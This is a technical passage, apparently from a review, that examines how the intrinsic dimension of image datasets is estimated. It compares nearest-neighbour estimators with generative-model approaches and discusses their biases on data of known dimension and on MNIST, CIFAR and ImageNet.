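Granata and Carnevale estimate dimension from distances along the manifold instead of straight-line distances in pixel space. They link each point to its k nearest neighbours and take the shortest path through the links as the distance between any two points. They then compare the distribution of these distances with the distribution on a d-dimensional sphere, and choose the d that fits best. They compare the distributions around the most common distance, where pairs are plentiful, so a thousand points or fewer can be enough for d = 10.

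The method assumes that this part of the distribution depends on d and hardly on the manifold's shape. Granata and Carnevale checked this for cubes, balls, spheres and normal distributions, and found that the curves for these shapes differed more at d = 20 than at 5 or 10. The links must also follow the manifold. If k is too large, some links cut across folds, and if it is too small, the network breaks into disconnected parts.

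*Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Gomtsyan, Mokrov and colleagues, 2019) introduced GeoMLE, which is designed to remove the errors caused by curvature and uneven density. It computes the maximum-likelihood estimate for a range of k, fits a quadratic curve to these estimates as a function of the distance T_k, and takes the curve's value at distance zero as the dimension. This assumes that curvature and density vary smoothly enough for the error to follow such a curve.

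The extrapolation is short when d is small but becomes very long as d grows. Pope and colleagues ran GeoMLE with k from 20 to 55, as its inventors recommend. At d = 26, the distance to the 55th neighbour is only 4% greater than the distance to the 20th, so GeoMLE has to extend a curve fitted over that narrow range to zero. Pope and colleagues also object that GeoMLE averages the local estimates rather than their inverses.

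Local principal component analysis finds the directions in which an image's neighbours vary and counts those with substantial variance. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* gives a common rule that counts a direction if its variance exceeds 5% of the largest. The method assumes that the neighbourhood is flat and that such a threshold separates real variation from noise and curvature. It also needs more than d neighbours to find d dimensions, since k neighbours can differ from an image in at most k independent directions.

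All of these methods work from the images themselves, whereas some newer ones first train an image generator and infer d from it.

### Anchors for large datasets

Finding the nearest neighbours of every ImageNet image by comparing all pairs would take about 850 billion distance calculations, each over 150,528 values. Pope and colleagues instead apply the formula only at a random fraction of the images, called *anchors*, but still search the whole dataset for each anchor's neighbours. With one image in a thousand as an anchor, ImageNet needs about 1.7 billion distance calculations. They tested this anchor ratio on GAN-generated images of tree frogs with 32 free input variables.

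The expected result stays the same because the anchors are a random sample of the images, and the loss of precision is small. With 1,300 anchors and k = 5, the relative standard error is about 1.4%, or roughly half a dimension at d = 40. Searching for neighbours only within a random thousandth of the dataset would take even less computation, but the neighbours would be farther away, so the estimate would describe the data at a coarser scale.

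### Why the answer depends on scale

Suppose points are scattered evenly through a sheet a metre wide and a centimetre thick. A ball with a radius of 10 centimetres cuts a disc out of the sheet, so the number of points in the ball grows as r² and the sheet appears two-dimensional. A ball with a radius of one millimetre fits inside the sheet, so the count grows as r³ and the sheet appears three-dimensional. Granata and Carnevale simulated such a sheet with 10,000 points and found both growth rates in the same plot. They regard neither answer as wrong, because each describes the data at a particular resolution.

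Nearest-neighbour methods don't let the user directly choose the scale at which they measure dimension, because the number of points determines how far away the neighbours are. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN gave a dimension of 2 on subsets of about 1,000 points, but the estimate rose on larger subsets, where neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect it. The researchers therefore recommend estimating the dimension on subsets of many sizes and looking for a range of sizes where the estimate stays constant.

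Estimates from small subsets are imprecise. Denti and colleagues show this with 5,000 points on a noisy spiral whose true dimension is 1. TwoNN gave 2.99 on all the points. On five randomly chosen points it gave 1.7, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.4. Their estimator, Gride, keeps every point but uses the ratio of the distances to two farther neighbours. With the 750th and 1,500th neighbours, it gave 1.00.

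These checks are much less informative for photographs. If d = 26, discarding 999 of every 1,000 images increases the distance to the nearest neighbour by only about 30%. An estimate that stays steady across all subset sizes has therefore been tested over only a narrow range of scales. A dataset a thousand times larger would bring the neighbours only 23% closer.

A finite set of images doesn't have a single correct dimension, since some curve passes through all of its points. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* and conclude that only the distribution behind the data has an intrinsic dimension. Estimating it from a sample requires assuming that the manifold doesn't bend too sharply between the sampled points. Kiani and colleagues constructed a curve that violates this assumption by passing near the corners of a high-dimensional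 cube. The curve has d = 1, but a million points drawn from it would have neighbours at nearly equal distances, so every nearest-neighbour estimator would give a high dimension.

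## Tests of the estimators on data of known dimension

Nearest-neighbour estimators assume that the data are nearly flat and evenly spread within each neighbourhood, which nobody can check for a collection of photographs. Researchers therefore test the estimators on data whose dimension d they know, or can at least limit, in advance. Most tests use shapes such as cubes and spheres, but Pope and colleagues also used generated images, which look much more like photographs.

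### Generated images with few free inputs

BigGAN is a generative adversarial network that turns a class label and a list of 128 random numbers, called latent entries, into a picture. Pope and colleagues used a version trained on ImageNet that produces colour pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, so D = 49,152. They chose one class, basenji dogs, set most of the latent entries to zero and drew the others at random. With ten free entries, for example, ten numbers determine each picture.

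The number of free entries in the generator's input, the *latent dimension*, is an upper bound on d. The generator is a chain of operations such as weighted sums and ReLUs, each of which can enlarge a small change in its input by at most a fixed factor. If we cover the range of the free entries with small boxes, the generator maps each box to a small patch of images, and the patches together cover the dataset. As the boxes shrink, so do the patches, and the number of patches grows no faster than the number of boxes, so the images cannot have more dimensions than there are free entries. They can have fewer if the generator ignores an entry or if two entries change the picture in the same way.

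The test is therefore one-sided. An estimate above the latent dimension must be wrong, but an estimate below it may be correct.

The table gives the estimates for 10,000 basenji images, with k from 3 to 25. The last column gives each published estimate multiplied by (k − 1)/(k − 2), which removes the second bias correction that Pope and colleagues seem to have applied.

| Latent dimension | Published estimates | Without the second correction |
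|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 to 2.2 | 2.2 to 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 to 5.7 | 5.2 to 5.9 |
| 8 | 6.1 to 12.0 | 12.2 to 12.5 |
| 16 | 10.5 to 19.2 | 20.0 to 21.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 to 27.9 | 29.1 to 32.0 |
| 64 | 20.0 to 32.3 | 32.9 to 40.0 |
| 128 | 20.0 to 31.7 | 32.1 to 40.0 |

The estimates rise with the latent dimension up to 64, then level off. At k = 10, for instance, the published estimate is 32.1 for 64 free entries and 31.7 for 128. The 10,000 images may be too few to reveal more dimensions, or BigGAN's basenjis may vary in only 30 or 40 ways however many entries are free, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations.

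With 16 free entries, no published estimate exceeded 19.2, so an estimate above 20 from 10,000 such images suggests more than 16 free variables. It doesn't suggest an upper limit, because 64 and 128 free entries gave the same result. The published ImageNet estimates, 26 to 43, are all above 20. ImageNet has about 130 times as many images, which should help, but at d = 40 the extra images bring the nearest neighbours only 11% closer.

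Another problem is that some estimates for small latent dimensions are too high. With eight free entries, the true dimension is at most eight, but the published estimates go up to 12.0. Without the second correction, every estimate for latent dimensions up to 16 is above the corresponding bound. If Pope and colleagues did apply that correction by mistake, the mistake accounts for part of the good agreement they reported at low dimension. A likely cause of the overestimate is that the set of images folds back on itself within the distance between neighbours.

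With ten free entries, the estimates for basenjis settled around 10 as the number of images grew. The estimates for pictures of coffee never reached 10 at any k, and Pope and colleagues saw the same in several other classes. They suggest that the coffee images do not have the full ten dimensions. That may be true, but this explanation assumes the estimator is accurate, which the test was meant to check.

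Pope and colleagues also tried TwoNN, GeoMLE and the graph-distance method on basenji images with ten free entries. TwoNN and GeoMLE gave estimates far above 10, and the graph-distance method gave estimates far below it. All three had worked on low-dimensional cubes, and GeoMLE had worked on high-dimensional ones too, so an estimator that works on cubes may still fail on images. Pope and colleagues chose the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) because of this comparison, but the comparison may have favoured it, because the second correction lowers the MLE but not TwoNN. The table suggests that without this correction the MLE would also have been too high, at about 14.

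Generated images differ from photographs in ways that could affect the estimates. They contain no camera noise, and they form a single connected set because the generator is continuous and its free entries vary over a connected range. Brown, Caterini and colleagues prove this in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) and argue that real image datasets consist of separate pieces, roughly one for each class.

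### Underestimates at high dimension

For shapes such as cubes, researchers know d exactly, so the test is two-sided. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, ran ten estimators on 24 standard shapes, with 2,500 points from each. These are the average estimates for four cubes:

| True d | MLE | TwoNN | ESS | DANCo |
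|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| 17 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| 24 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| 70 | 35.7 | 40.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |

MLE and TwoNN, which use only distances, increasingly underestimate the true dimension d as it grows. MLE is 13% too low at d = 10 and 49% too low at d = 70. ESS and DANCo, which also use angles, stay close to the true value.

The distance methods fail because high-dimensional neighbourhoods are large. Suppose 2,500 points fill a cube of side 1. A ball with 1/2,500 of the cube's volume has a radius of 0.01 at d = 2, 0.42 at d = 10, 0.94 at d = 24 and 1.9 at d = 70. Even the centre of the cube is 0.5 from each face, so at d = 70 most of the ball lies outside the cube. This is an extreme form of the edge effect that Granata and Carnevale describe.

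A shape without edges has the same problem in a milder form. On a sphere, the number of points within distance r also grows more slowly than r^d once r is comparable to the sphere's radius. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, MLE estimated a dimension of 15.1 and TwoNN 16.7 from 2,000 points on a 20-dimensional sphere.

Estimates improve very slowly with more data. On the same sphere, MLE gave 13.5 with 500 points, so quadrupling the data closed only about a quarter of the gap to the true dimension. At d = 20, quadrupling the data brings neighbours only 7% closer. Binnie and colleagues compared estimators on samples of 625 to 5,000 points and found that most worked very well at low d but struggled above about six dimensions. Brown and colleagues raise the same concern about estimates for single ImageNet classes, which each have few images.

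Binnie and colleagues show that the error can go in either direction, so an estimate cannot be treated as a lower limit. They sampled 2,500 points from the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, which is six-dimensional, and stored each rotation as 16 numbers. As k grew, the MLE estimate settled above 6 for the rotations and below 6 for a six-dimensional sphere.

### The Eckmann–Ruelle limit

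In 1992 the mathematical physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle derived an upper limit on the correlation dimension that can be estimated from a given number of points. The correlation dimension is found by counting the pairs of points closer than a given distance and measuring the slope of that count against distance on logarithmic axes.

A dataset of n points contains about n²/2 pairs. Let L be its diameter, the largest distance between any two points. If the fraction of pairs closer than r is (r/L)^d, we expect about (n²/2) × (r/L)^d such pairs. There must be at least one pair to count, so, ignoring the factor of 1/2,

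d ≤ 2 log n / log(L/r).

The slope is meaningful only at distances r much smaller than the diameter L. If we take r = L/10, the largest dimension we can estimate from n points is 2 log₁₀ n. This is equivalent to the rule Granata and Carnevale cite, that estimating a dimension d takes at least 10^(d/2) points. The limit is 6.8 for 2,500 points, 8 for 10,000 and 12.2 for ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

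MLE returns values far above these limits, such as 35.7 for the cube and up to 43 for ImageNet, because it uses the nearest neighbours at any distance and does not need pairs at a tenth of the diameter. If the neighbours lie at nearly equal distances, the estimate can be arbitrarily large.

If the number of points within distance r of an image grows as r^d across the whole dataset, the image's nearest neighbour lies at about n^(-1/d) of the distance to the farthest points, where n is the number of images. For 1.3 million images, that is 24% at d = 10, 58% at d = 26 and 72% at d = 43. An estimate of 43 therefore describes how images are spread over distances comparable to the size of the whole dataset, where there is little reason to expect the manifold to be flat or the density to be constant.

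The limit depends on two questionable choices. One is the ratio L/r. With r = L/2 instead of L/10, the limit for ImageNet rises from 12.2 to about 41. The other is the assumption that the fraction of close pairs is (r/L)^d for every r up to the diameter, which Binnie and colleagues point out is not true in general. In a 70-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the diagonal is 8.4 long, but two random points are typically only 3.4 apart. About half of all pairs are within that distance, but the formula predicts almost none. The limit is therefore a rough guide to how much data an estimate at small distances needs, not an upper bound on what an estimator can return.

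### Methods that correct the underestimate

DANCo (Dimensionality from Angle and Norm Concentration) corrects the bias by simulation. For each point, it records the distance to the nearest neighbour divided by the distance to a farther one. It also records the angles between the directions to the neighbours, which cluster more tightly as d grows. It then simulates the same number of points in balls of dimension one, two and so on, and calculates the same statistics for each ball. The estimate is the dimension of the ball whose statistics best match those of the data. Points in the simulated balls have as few close neighbours as points in the data, so the resulting bias largely cancels.

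Expected simplex skewness (ESS) also uses the angles between neighbours. Local principal component analysis returned 11, 18, 25 and 71 for the four cubes, which is the number of coordinates used to store each of them, so its equally good result on the 70-dimensional cube is misleading. Its estimates also depend heavily on the threshold rule. Binnie and colleagues applied eight such rules to the 70-dimensional cube, with k = 80, and got estimates from 1 to 55.

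DANCo's correction works only if the data resemble the simulated balls. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 2,500 points from a 70-dimensional normal distribution and multiplying each point by its own random factor, which typically varied by about 25%. The dimension is still 70, but DANCo's estimate fell from 71.9 to 22.8. A point with a large factor lies far from the centre, and most of its neighbours have smaller factors and so lie towards the centre. The angles between neighbours averaged about 48 degrees instead of 65, smaller than in any of the simulated balls. The mismatch was smallest for low-dimensional balls, so DANCo chose one of those.

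This failure matters for photographs because differences in contrast between pictures have the same effect as the random factor. Huang and colleagues chose an amount of variation within the range they measured in 17 classes of images. Matching how tightly the angles cluster, but not their average, brought the estimate back up to 66.7.

Estimates can also be wrong when a shape bends more in some directions than in others. In *HomID*, Das, Iosue and Albert (2025) built five sets of test data from shapes that bend this way but look the same from every point, so uneven density cannot cause errors. One example is the set of all pairs of perpendicular unit vectors in ordinary space, which has d = 3 but takes six numbers per pair to store. Six estimators, including MLE, TwoNN and DANCo, did worse on four of the five sets than on earlier benchmarks. Distorting ordinary spheres unevenly also made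 the estimates worse, so good results on cubes and spheres probably overstate how well the methods work on real data.

### Noise, curvature and uneven sampling

Noise raises estimates, especially at low d. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* reports tests on 18 shapes with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every coordinate. For 2,000 points on a helix, a curve with d = 1 in three-dimensional space, MLE gave 1.9 and TwoNN gave 3.0. For a five-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in ten-dimensional space, MLE gave 6.2, TwoNN gave 7.8, and DANCo gave 10.0, the ambient dimension.

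Noise inflates the estimates more as the sample grows, as it did for Facco and colleagues' noisy plane. TwoNN's estimate for the five-dimensional sphere rose from 7.0 with 500 points to 7.8 with 2,000. Noise can also hide an underestimate by offsetting it, as when it raised the MLE estimate for the 20-dimensional sphere from 15.1 to 19.0.

Huang and colleagues tested DANCo on 24 shapes. Adding noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours raised its average error from 6.8% to 27.7%. When they replaced its distance ratio with the one used by Gride, which ignores the nearest neighbours, the average error was higher on clean data, at 9.4%, but rose only to 17.6% with the noise.

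Curvature affects the estimates to the extent that the manifold bends between neighbouring points. In the survey, changing the radius of a five-dimensional sphere from 0.01 to 100 had no effect on any of the eight estimators. A smaller sphere bends more sharply, but its points are also closer together, so each neighbourhood covers the same fraction of it. On a three-dimensional shape whose curvature varies from place to place, MLE gave 3.4 with 500 points and 3.2 with 2,000, while TwoNN stayed between 3.0 and 3.1.

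Uneven sampling caused much larger errors. The experimenters drew 2,000 points from spheres of 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, first evenly and then from a skewed distribution that crowded them into part of the sphere. With even sampling, MLE gave 4.9, 8.9 and 15.1. With skewed sampling, it gave 5.0, 5.7 and 5.7, so it could no longer distinguish 10 dimensions from 20. On the skewed samples from those two spheres, TwoNN gave 6.4 for both, and DANCo gave 7.0 and 6.9.

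### Ranking datasets and measuring them

Inaccurate estimates can still rank datasets correctly by dimension. MLE ranked the four cubes correctly even though its estimates were up to 49% too low, and it ranked the generated basenji images correctly up to a latent dimension of 64. In both tests, the datasets differed in dimension but were otherwise alike.

The estimators order datasets by dimension less reliably when the datasets differ in other ways. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, MLE gave 5.8 for a ten-dimensional set with very uneven density and 6.4 for a curved six-dimensional set. Noise can also reverse the order. With noise added, TwoNN gave 3.0 for the one-dimensional helix and 2.5 for a two-dimensional rolled-up sheet. MNIST and ImageNet differ in density, noise and curvature as well as in dimension, so the tests offer only limited support for ranking them by their estimates.

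The tests support the absolute values even less at high d. Estimates for a 70-dimensional cube can fall between 36 and 40, well within the range of 26 to 43 published for ImageNet. The gap was larger in Pope and colleagues' own experiments, where CIFAR-10 images with 256-dimensional noise added gave estimates of at most 28. The ImageNet estimates are therefore compatible with a true dimension in the hundreds.

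## Nearest-neighbour estimates for real image datasets

Pope and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) to seven common image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. CelebA contains celebrity faces, MS-COCO contains everyday scenes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

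The table gives their estimates for four values of k, the number of neighbours. They seem to have applied the second bias correction, and the last column gives the range of estimates for the same values of k without it.

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | Without the second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 to 15 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 18 to 20 |
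| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 | 22 to 25 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 | 18 to 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 | 26 to 28 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 | 38 to 44 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 | 45 to 52 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the highest estimate in its row is less than 1% of that. For ImageNet, the estimate of 52 is 0.03% of the 150,528 values in an image.

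Other published estimates support the last column of the table. Huang and colleagues quote MLE estimates of 13.3 to 14.1 for MNIST from Stanczuk and colleagues. These are close to the 14 to 15 in the table and higher than any MLE estimate Pope and colleagues published for MNIST.

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, re-estimated the intrinsic dimension of several image datasets to compare them with collections of network weights. They used the same formula and the same four values of k, and got 7 to 12 for MNIST and 12 to 24 for CIFAR-10, very close to the published values above. Their estimates also rise with k in the same proportions, so they probably used the same software. If so, the match shows that the calculation is repeatable, but not that the values are right.

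The order of six of the seven datasets does not depend on k, but CelebA's position does, contrary to what Pope and colleagues state. Its estimated dimension ties with SVHN's and is below CIFAR-100's at k = 3, is above CIFAR-100's at k = 10, and ties with CIFAR-10's at k = 20.

CelebA is also the only dataset whose estimates still depend strongly on k in the last column. They rise by half, while the others vary by at most about 16%. Near-duplicate photographs could cause this by making the distance to the nearest neighbour unusually short, which lowers the estimate most when k is small.

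### Four methods on the same images

Pope and colleagues also ran three other estimators on four of the datasets:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE (k = 5) | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Graph distance | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The estimates for CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of 14. The ranking of the datasets also depends on the method. MLE gives MNIST the lowest dimension, while the other three methods give SVHN the lowest. TwoNN also gives MNIST a higher dimension than both CIFAR datasets. The only ordering common to all four methods is that SVHN has a lower dimension than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

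Two of the methods have known weaknesses that fit these results. GeoMLE extrapolates a curve from a narrow range of distances down to zero, which is unreliable when d is large. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a 2025 thesis, reports that GeoMLE diverged on the 698 pictures of a sculpted face with its default range of 20 to 55 neighbours, which Pope and colleagues also used. The graph-distance method barely distinguishes the datasets, giving nearly the same estimate for handwritten digits as for photographs.

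TwoNN is harder to dismiss, because it uses almost the same information as MLE with a small k. Pope and colleagues give two reasons for preferring MLE. First, when they tested the estimators on generated basenji images with ten free inputs, MLE came closest to ten, though the second correction may have helped it. Second, the alternatives "deviate from expectation" on real datasets. For example, TwoNN ranks MNIST above CIFAR-100, which they say contradicts both intuition and the other estimators.

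The appeal to intuition is partly circular. Handwritten digits seem simple partly because they are easy to classify, and the paper goes on to argue that low-dimensional datasets are easier to learn. Discarding estimators that give easy datasets a high dimension makes the remaining ones more likely to show that pattern, whether or not it is real. Still, a digit is a few pen strokes on a black background, so it is reasonable to doubt a method that finds more variation there than in photographs of a hundred kinds of object.

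Newer estimates suggest that the odd ranking did not come from TwoNN. In 2026, Huang and colleagues applied several estimators to single classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the estimates from their modified version of DANCo, which compares how tightly the angles between neighbours cluster but ignores the average angle.

| Class | TwoNN | DANCo | Modified DANCo |
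|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 7 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| MNIST, digit 3 | 14.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10, bird | 25.6 | 18.8 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10, cat | 26.1 | 21.2 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, koala | 31.3 | 24.9 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet, butterfly | 36.1 | 28.1 | 58.8 |

Here TwoNN gives lower estimates for digits than for CIFAR-10, and lower estimates for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, as intuition suggests. Its estimates for digits are close to the 15 that Pope and colleagues got for all of MNIST. Its estimates for CIFAR-10 classes are more than twice the 11 they got for CIFAR-10, but close to the 26 to 28 that MLE gives without the second correction.

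A single class could differ in dimension from the whole dataset, but a gap this large more likely comes from the software or settings Pope and colleagues used for TwoNN. If so, TwoNN and MLE roughly agree on CIFAR-10, and the strongest example against TwoNN no longer holds.

Later papers also favour MLE. Konz and Mazurowski use it by default, with k = 20, because Pope and colleagues found it more reliable, but they also repeat all their own experiments with TwoNN. Brown and colleagues follow Pope and colleagues in using MLE. Similar estimates from these papers therefore share any bias that MLE has.

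### Estimates that correct for bias

Both TwoNN and MLE underestimate high dimensions when the sample is small, so the true values for photographs may be higher than the estimates. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) try to correct this using only the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours.

Let T_1 and T_2 be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let d be the intrinsic dimension. If the data around each point are flat and evenly spread, log(T_2/T_1) averages 1/d. Taking the logarithm again turns d into a shift, because −log log(T_2/T_1) averages log d + 0.577. This relationship is slightly off for finite samples, so Ong and colleagues simulate normally distributed data with the same number of points and known d, fit a straight line to the results, and use it to convert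 the average into a dimension.

Their estimates for MNIST digits and CIFAR-100 are higher than those from TwoNN and Gride. On spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, their method recovered the true dimension, while the older methods underestimated it by more as the dimension rose. But for the image data they fitted the line only to simulations with d between 10 and 40, so the correction assumes that the true dimension is roughly in that range.

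They also trained networks to compress each MNIST image to a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. The average error was 0.0143 with lists as long as TwoNN's estimate and 0.0119 with lists as long as their own, higher estimate. Longer lists did not help. This only weakly supports the higher estimate, because a network may need more than d numbers to encode d-dimensional data. For example, a closed loop has d = 1, but no continuous map can turn every point on it into a different single number.

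*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* compares a wider set of methods on 6,742 images of the digit 1. The survey's own runs gave estimates of 7.9 for a local variant of MLE, 9.0 for MLE, 13.0 for TwoNN, 15.4 for local principal component analysis and 84.7 for a version of it that allows for curvature. The survey treats 8 to 11 as the accepted range, but that range also comes from estimates, so it can't be used to determine which method is right.

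The pictures of the sculpted face are a better check because they vary in only three known ways. TwoNN estimated their dimension at 3.5 and MLE at 4.3, while local principal component analysis gave 10.1 and its curvature-corrected version gave 25.7. Since the curvature-corrected version overestimated the dimension of these pictures more than eightfold, its very high estimate for the digit 1 deserves little weight.

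### One manifold or many

Reporting a single d for a dataset assumes that d is the same everywhere. Brown and colleagues argue instead for the *union of manifolds* hypothesis, that image data lie on several separate manifolds that may have different dimensions. For example, describing the ways of writing an 8 probably takes more variables than describing the ways of writing a 1. They give evidence for both the separation and the differences in dimension.

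The evidence that image data lie in separate pieces comes from image generators. A single generator produces a connected set of images, so it cannot reproduce separate pieces without also generating images in the gaps. Brown and colleagues therefore compared one generator trained on a whole dataset with a set of generators each trained on one class, using the same total computation. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators.

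With one type of generator, the Wasserstein autoencoder, training a separate model for each class reduced the FID from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Separate models have more parameters in total than a single model, so Brown and colleagues also divided the images at random instead of by class. This gave worse FIDs than a single model, 23.7 and 154.7, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain.

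On CIFAR-100, separate models per class did much worse than a single model, with an FID of 209.9 against 145.0. Brown and colleagues attribute this to each class having only 500 images. When they clustered CIFAR-100 into just ten groups, the FID fell to 134.3, which supports their explanation. With another type of generator, however, the same division worsened the FID from 198.4 to 217.8. On SVHN, the Wasserstein autoencoder did slightly better with random groups than with classes, though the difference was within the margin of error.

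The gains may also arise because a generator that only draws the digit 3 has an easier task than one that draws all ten digits, even if the classes touch. The random division does not rule this out, because each random group still contains every class. Brown and colleagues call separation the simplest explanation, and accept that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may be connected. The experiment is good evidence that classes form distinct clusters, but not that the gaps between them are completely empty.

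For the second part, they applied MLE to each class separately in six datasets. The estimates varied widely between classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not in SVHN. To check that this was not due to chance, they drew 11 random subsets of 1,000 images from each class, or 300 for CIFAR-100, and repeated the estimate on each. In every dataset except SVHN, the estimates varied much less between subsets of a class than between classes. SVHN may be an exception because its images of house numbers have a similar range of backgrounds, colours and lighting for every digit, and these probably account for most of the variation between images.

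The subsets rule out random error but not consistent bias. If one class is noisier or more unevenly spread than another, every subset of it will give a shifted estimate. In *3L-D* (2026), TwoNN and MLE gave different dimensions for photographs taken at six light levels, from daylight to near darkness. The paper attributes the differences to noise and finds no evidence of separate manifolds. Noise alone is less likely to explain differences between classes of objects, but contrast and density also vary between classes.

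If dimension differs within a dataset, the dataset-wide estimate is an average that gives most weight to the low-dimensional parts. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this with 128,000 generated pictures of golden retrievers. For half of them, all 120 inputs of the generator varied, and MLE gave a dimension of 22. For the other half, only one input varied, and MLE gave 3. For the whole set it gave 5. The formula predicts this result, because MLE averages the inverses of the local estimates, and the average of 1/22 and 1/3 is 1/5.3.

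The dimension used in the theorems can be quite different from this average. Covering several manifolds with small boxes takes as many boxes in total as covering each one separately. As the boxes shrink, the manifold with the highest dimension accounts for nearly all of them, so the Minkowski dimension of the whole dataset is the highest dimension of any of its parts. With an ImageNet estimate of 43, some classes could still have a much higher dimension, and those classes would eventually limit how fast the guaranteed error falls. The dimension d may also vary within one class, which Brown and colleagues say their hypothesis does not cover.

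### Resolution, contrast and distance

Shrinking an image replaces groups of pixels with weighted averages. This can't add new ways for the images to vary, so the dataset's true dimension can't rise, but it may fall if fine details disappear.

Pope and colleagues resized images from four datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and estimated the intrinsic dimension of random pairs of classes. At k = 5, ImageNet pairs averaged 21.6, compared with 38 for the whole dataset at full size. CIFAR-10 pairs, which needed no resizing, averaged 18.3, compared with 21 for the whole dataset. The gap between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 shrank from 17 to about 3.

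Some of the fall for ImageNet may come from using fewer images, since a pair of classes has about 2,600 and the full dataset has 1.3 million. Much of ImageNet's higher dimension in the first table probably comes from its larger images and larger sample rather than from more varied subjects.

Zeng and colleagues resized their images to 28 by 28 pixels, and their estimates for CIFAR-10 were 1 or 2 below those of Pope and colleagues. Their estimates for MNIST were also up to 1 lower, even though its images are already 28 by 28, so the difference may have nothing to do with resizing. Kiani and colleagues, who estimated dimension with a diffusion model, found that shrinking the images reduced D faster than d for some datasets. They call this limited evidence that d does not grow in step with the number of pixels.

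Changing how images are represented can change the estimate much more than resizing them. Zeng and colleagues trained a network called an autoencoder to compress images into short lists of numbers, then measured distances between the lists instead of between pixels. At k = 20, the estimate rose from 24 to 44 for CIFAR-10 and from 17 to 31 for SVHN. An encoder cannot add dimensions, for the same reason that a generator cannot, so either the pixel estimates are too low or the autoencoder estimates are too high.

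Huang and colleagues found an even larger change when they adjusted the contrast of ImageNet's koala pictures by subtracting each picture's average pixel value and dividing by its standard deviation. The adjustment removes differences in overall brightness and contrast, so it can lower the true dimension by at most two. But DANCo's estimate rose from 24.9 to 72.2, and the modified version's from 45.0 to 70.0.

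Distances between raw pixels depend heavily on brightness and contrast, so a low-contrast picture can be a close neighbour of many pictures that look nothing like it. After the adjustment, the neighbours depend more on what the pictures show. The two versions of DANCo then nearly agree, which suggests that the true dimension of koala pictures, though unknown, is closer to 70 than to 25.

### How far d is below the number of pixels

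Nearly all of these estimates are far below D. The highest estimate for CIFAR-10 is 96, or 3% of 3,072. For MNIST, the highest value above is 85 for a single digit, or 11% of 784, and estimates based on diffusion models reach about 150. The clear exception is DANCo, which often gave values close to D in the survey's own runs on real datasets. Huang and colleagues' implementation of DANCo gave 14 and 20 for two MNIST digits, so the survey's high values probably came from the calculation, not the images.

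MLE's tendency to underestimate does not explain such a large gap. When Pope and colleagues added noise that varied in 2,560 independent ways to CIFAR-10 images, the estimate at k = 5 rose from 21 to 197, which is far below 2,560 but about nine times the estimate for the original images. If the original images varied by similar amounts in thousands of independent ways, MLE would have returned an estimate much higher than 21.

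Nearest-neighbour estimates reflect only variation large enough to affect the distances between neighbouring images. Fine texture could vary in hundreds of additional ways and hardly change those distances. The estimates support a dimension far below the number of pixels, but for CIFAR-10 they range from 7 to 96.

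## Estimating dimension with generative models

Nearest-neighbour estimators use only the distances between images in the dataset, and when d is high even the closest images are far apart. Another way to estimate d is to train a generative model on the images. If the model has learned the distribution of the data, the images it produces lie on the same d-dimensional manifold as the originals, so it should be possible to work out d from the model.

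Estimating dimension with a generative model might take fewer images than a nearest-neighbour method needs. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), for example, estimates the dimension d at a point from only the few images around it. A network uses the same weights for every image, so training on one handwritten 7 also changes how it treats the other 7s. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, attribute their method's accuracy at high d to the assumptions built into the network, which let it learn from fewer examples. These assumptions only help if they suit the data.

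This work uses two kinds of generative model. A normalizing flow turns simple random noise into data through a series of reversible steps, so one can calculate the probability density it assigns to any point. A diffusion model removes noise by estimating the score, the gradient of the log density.

### Adding noise and measuring the density

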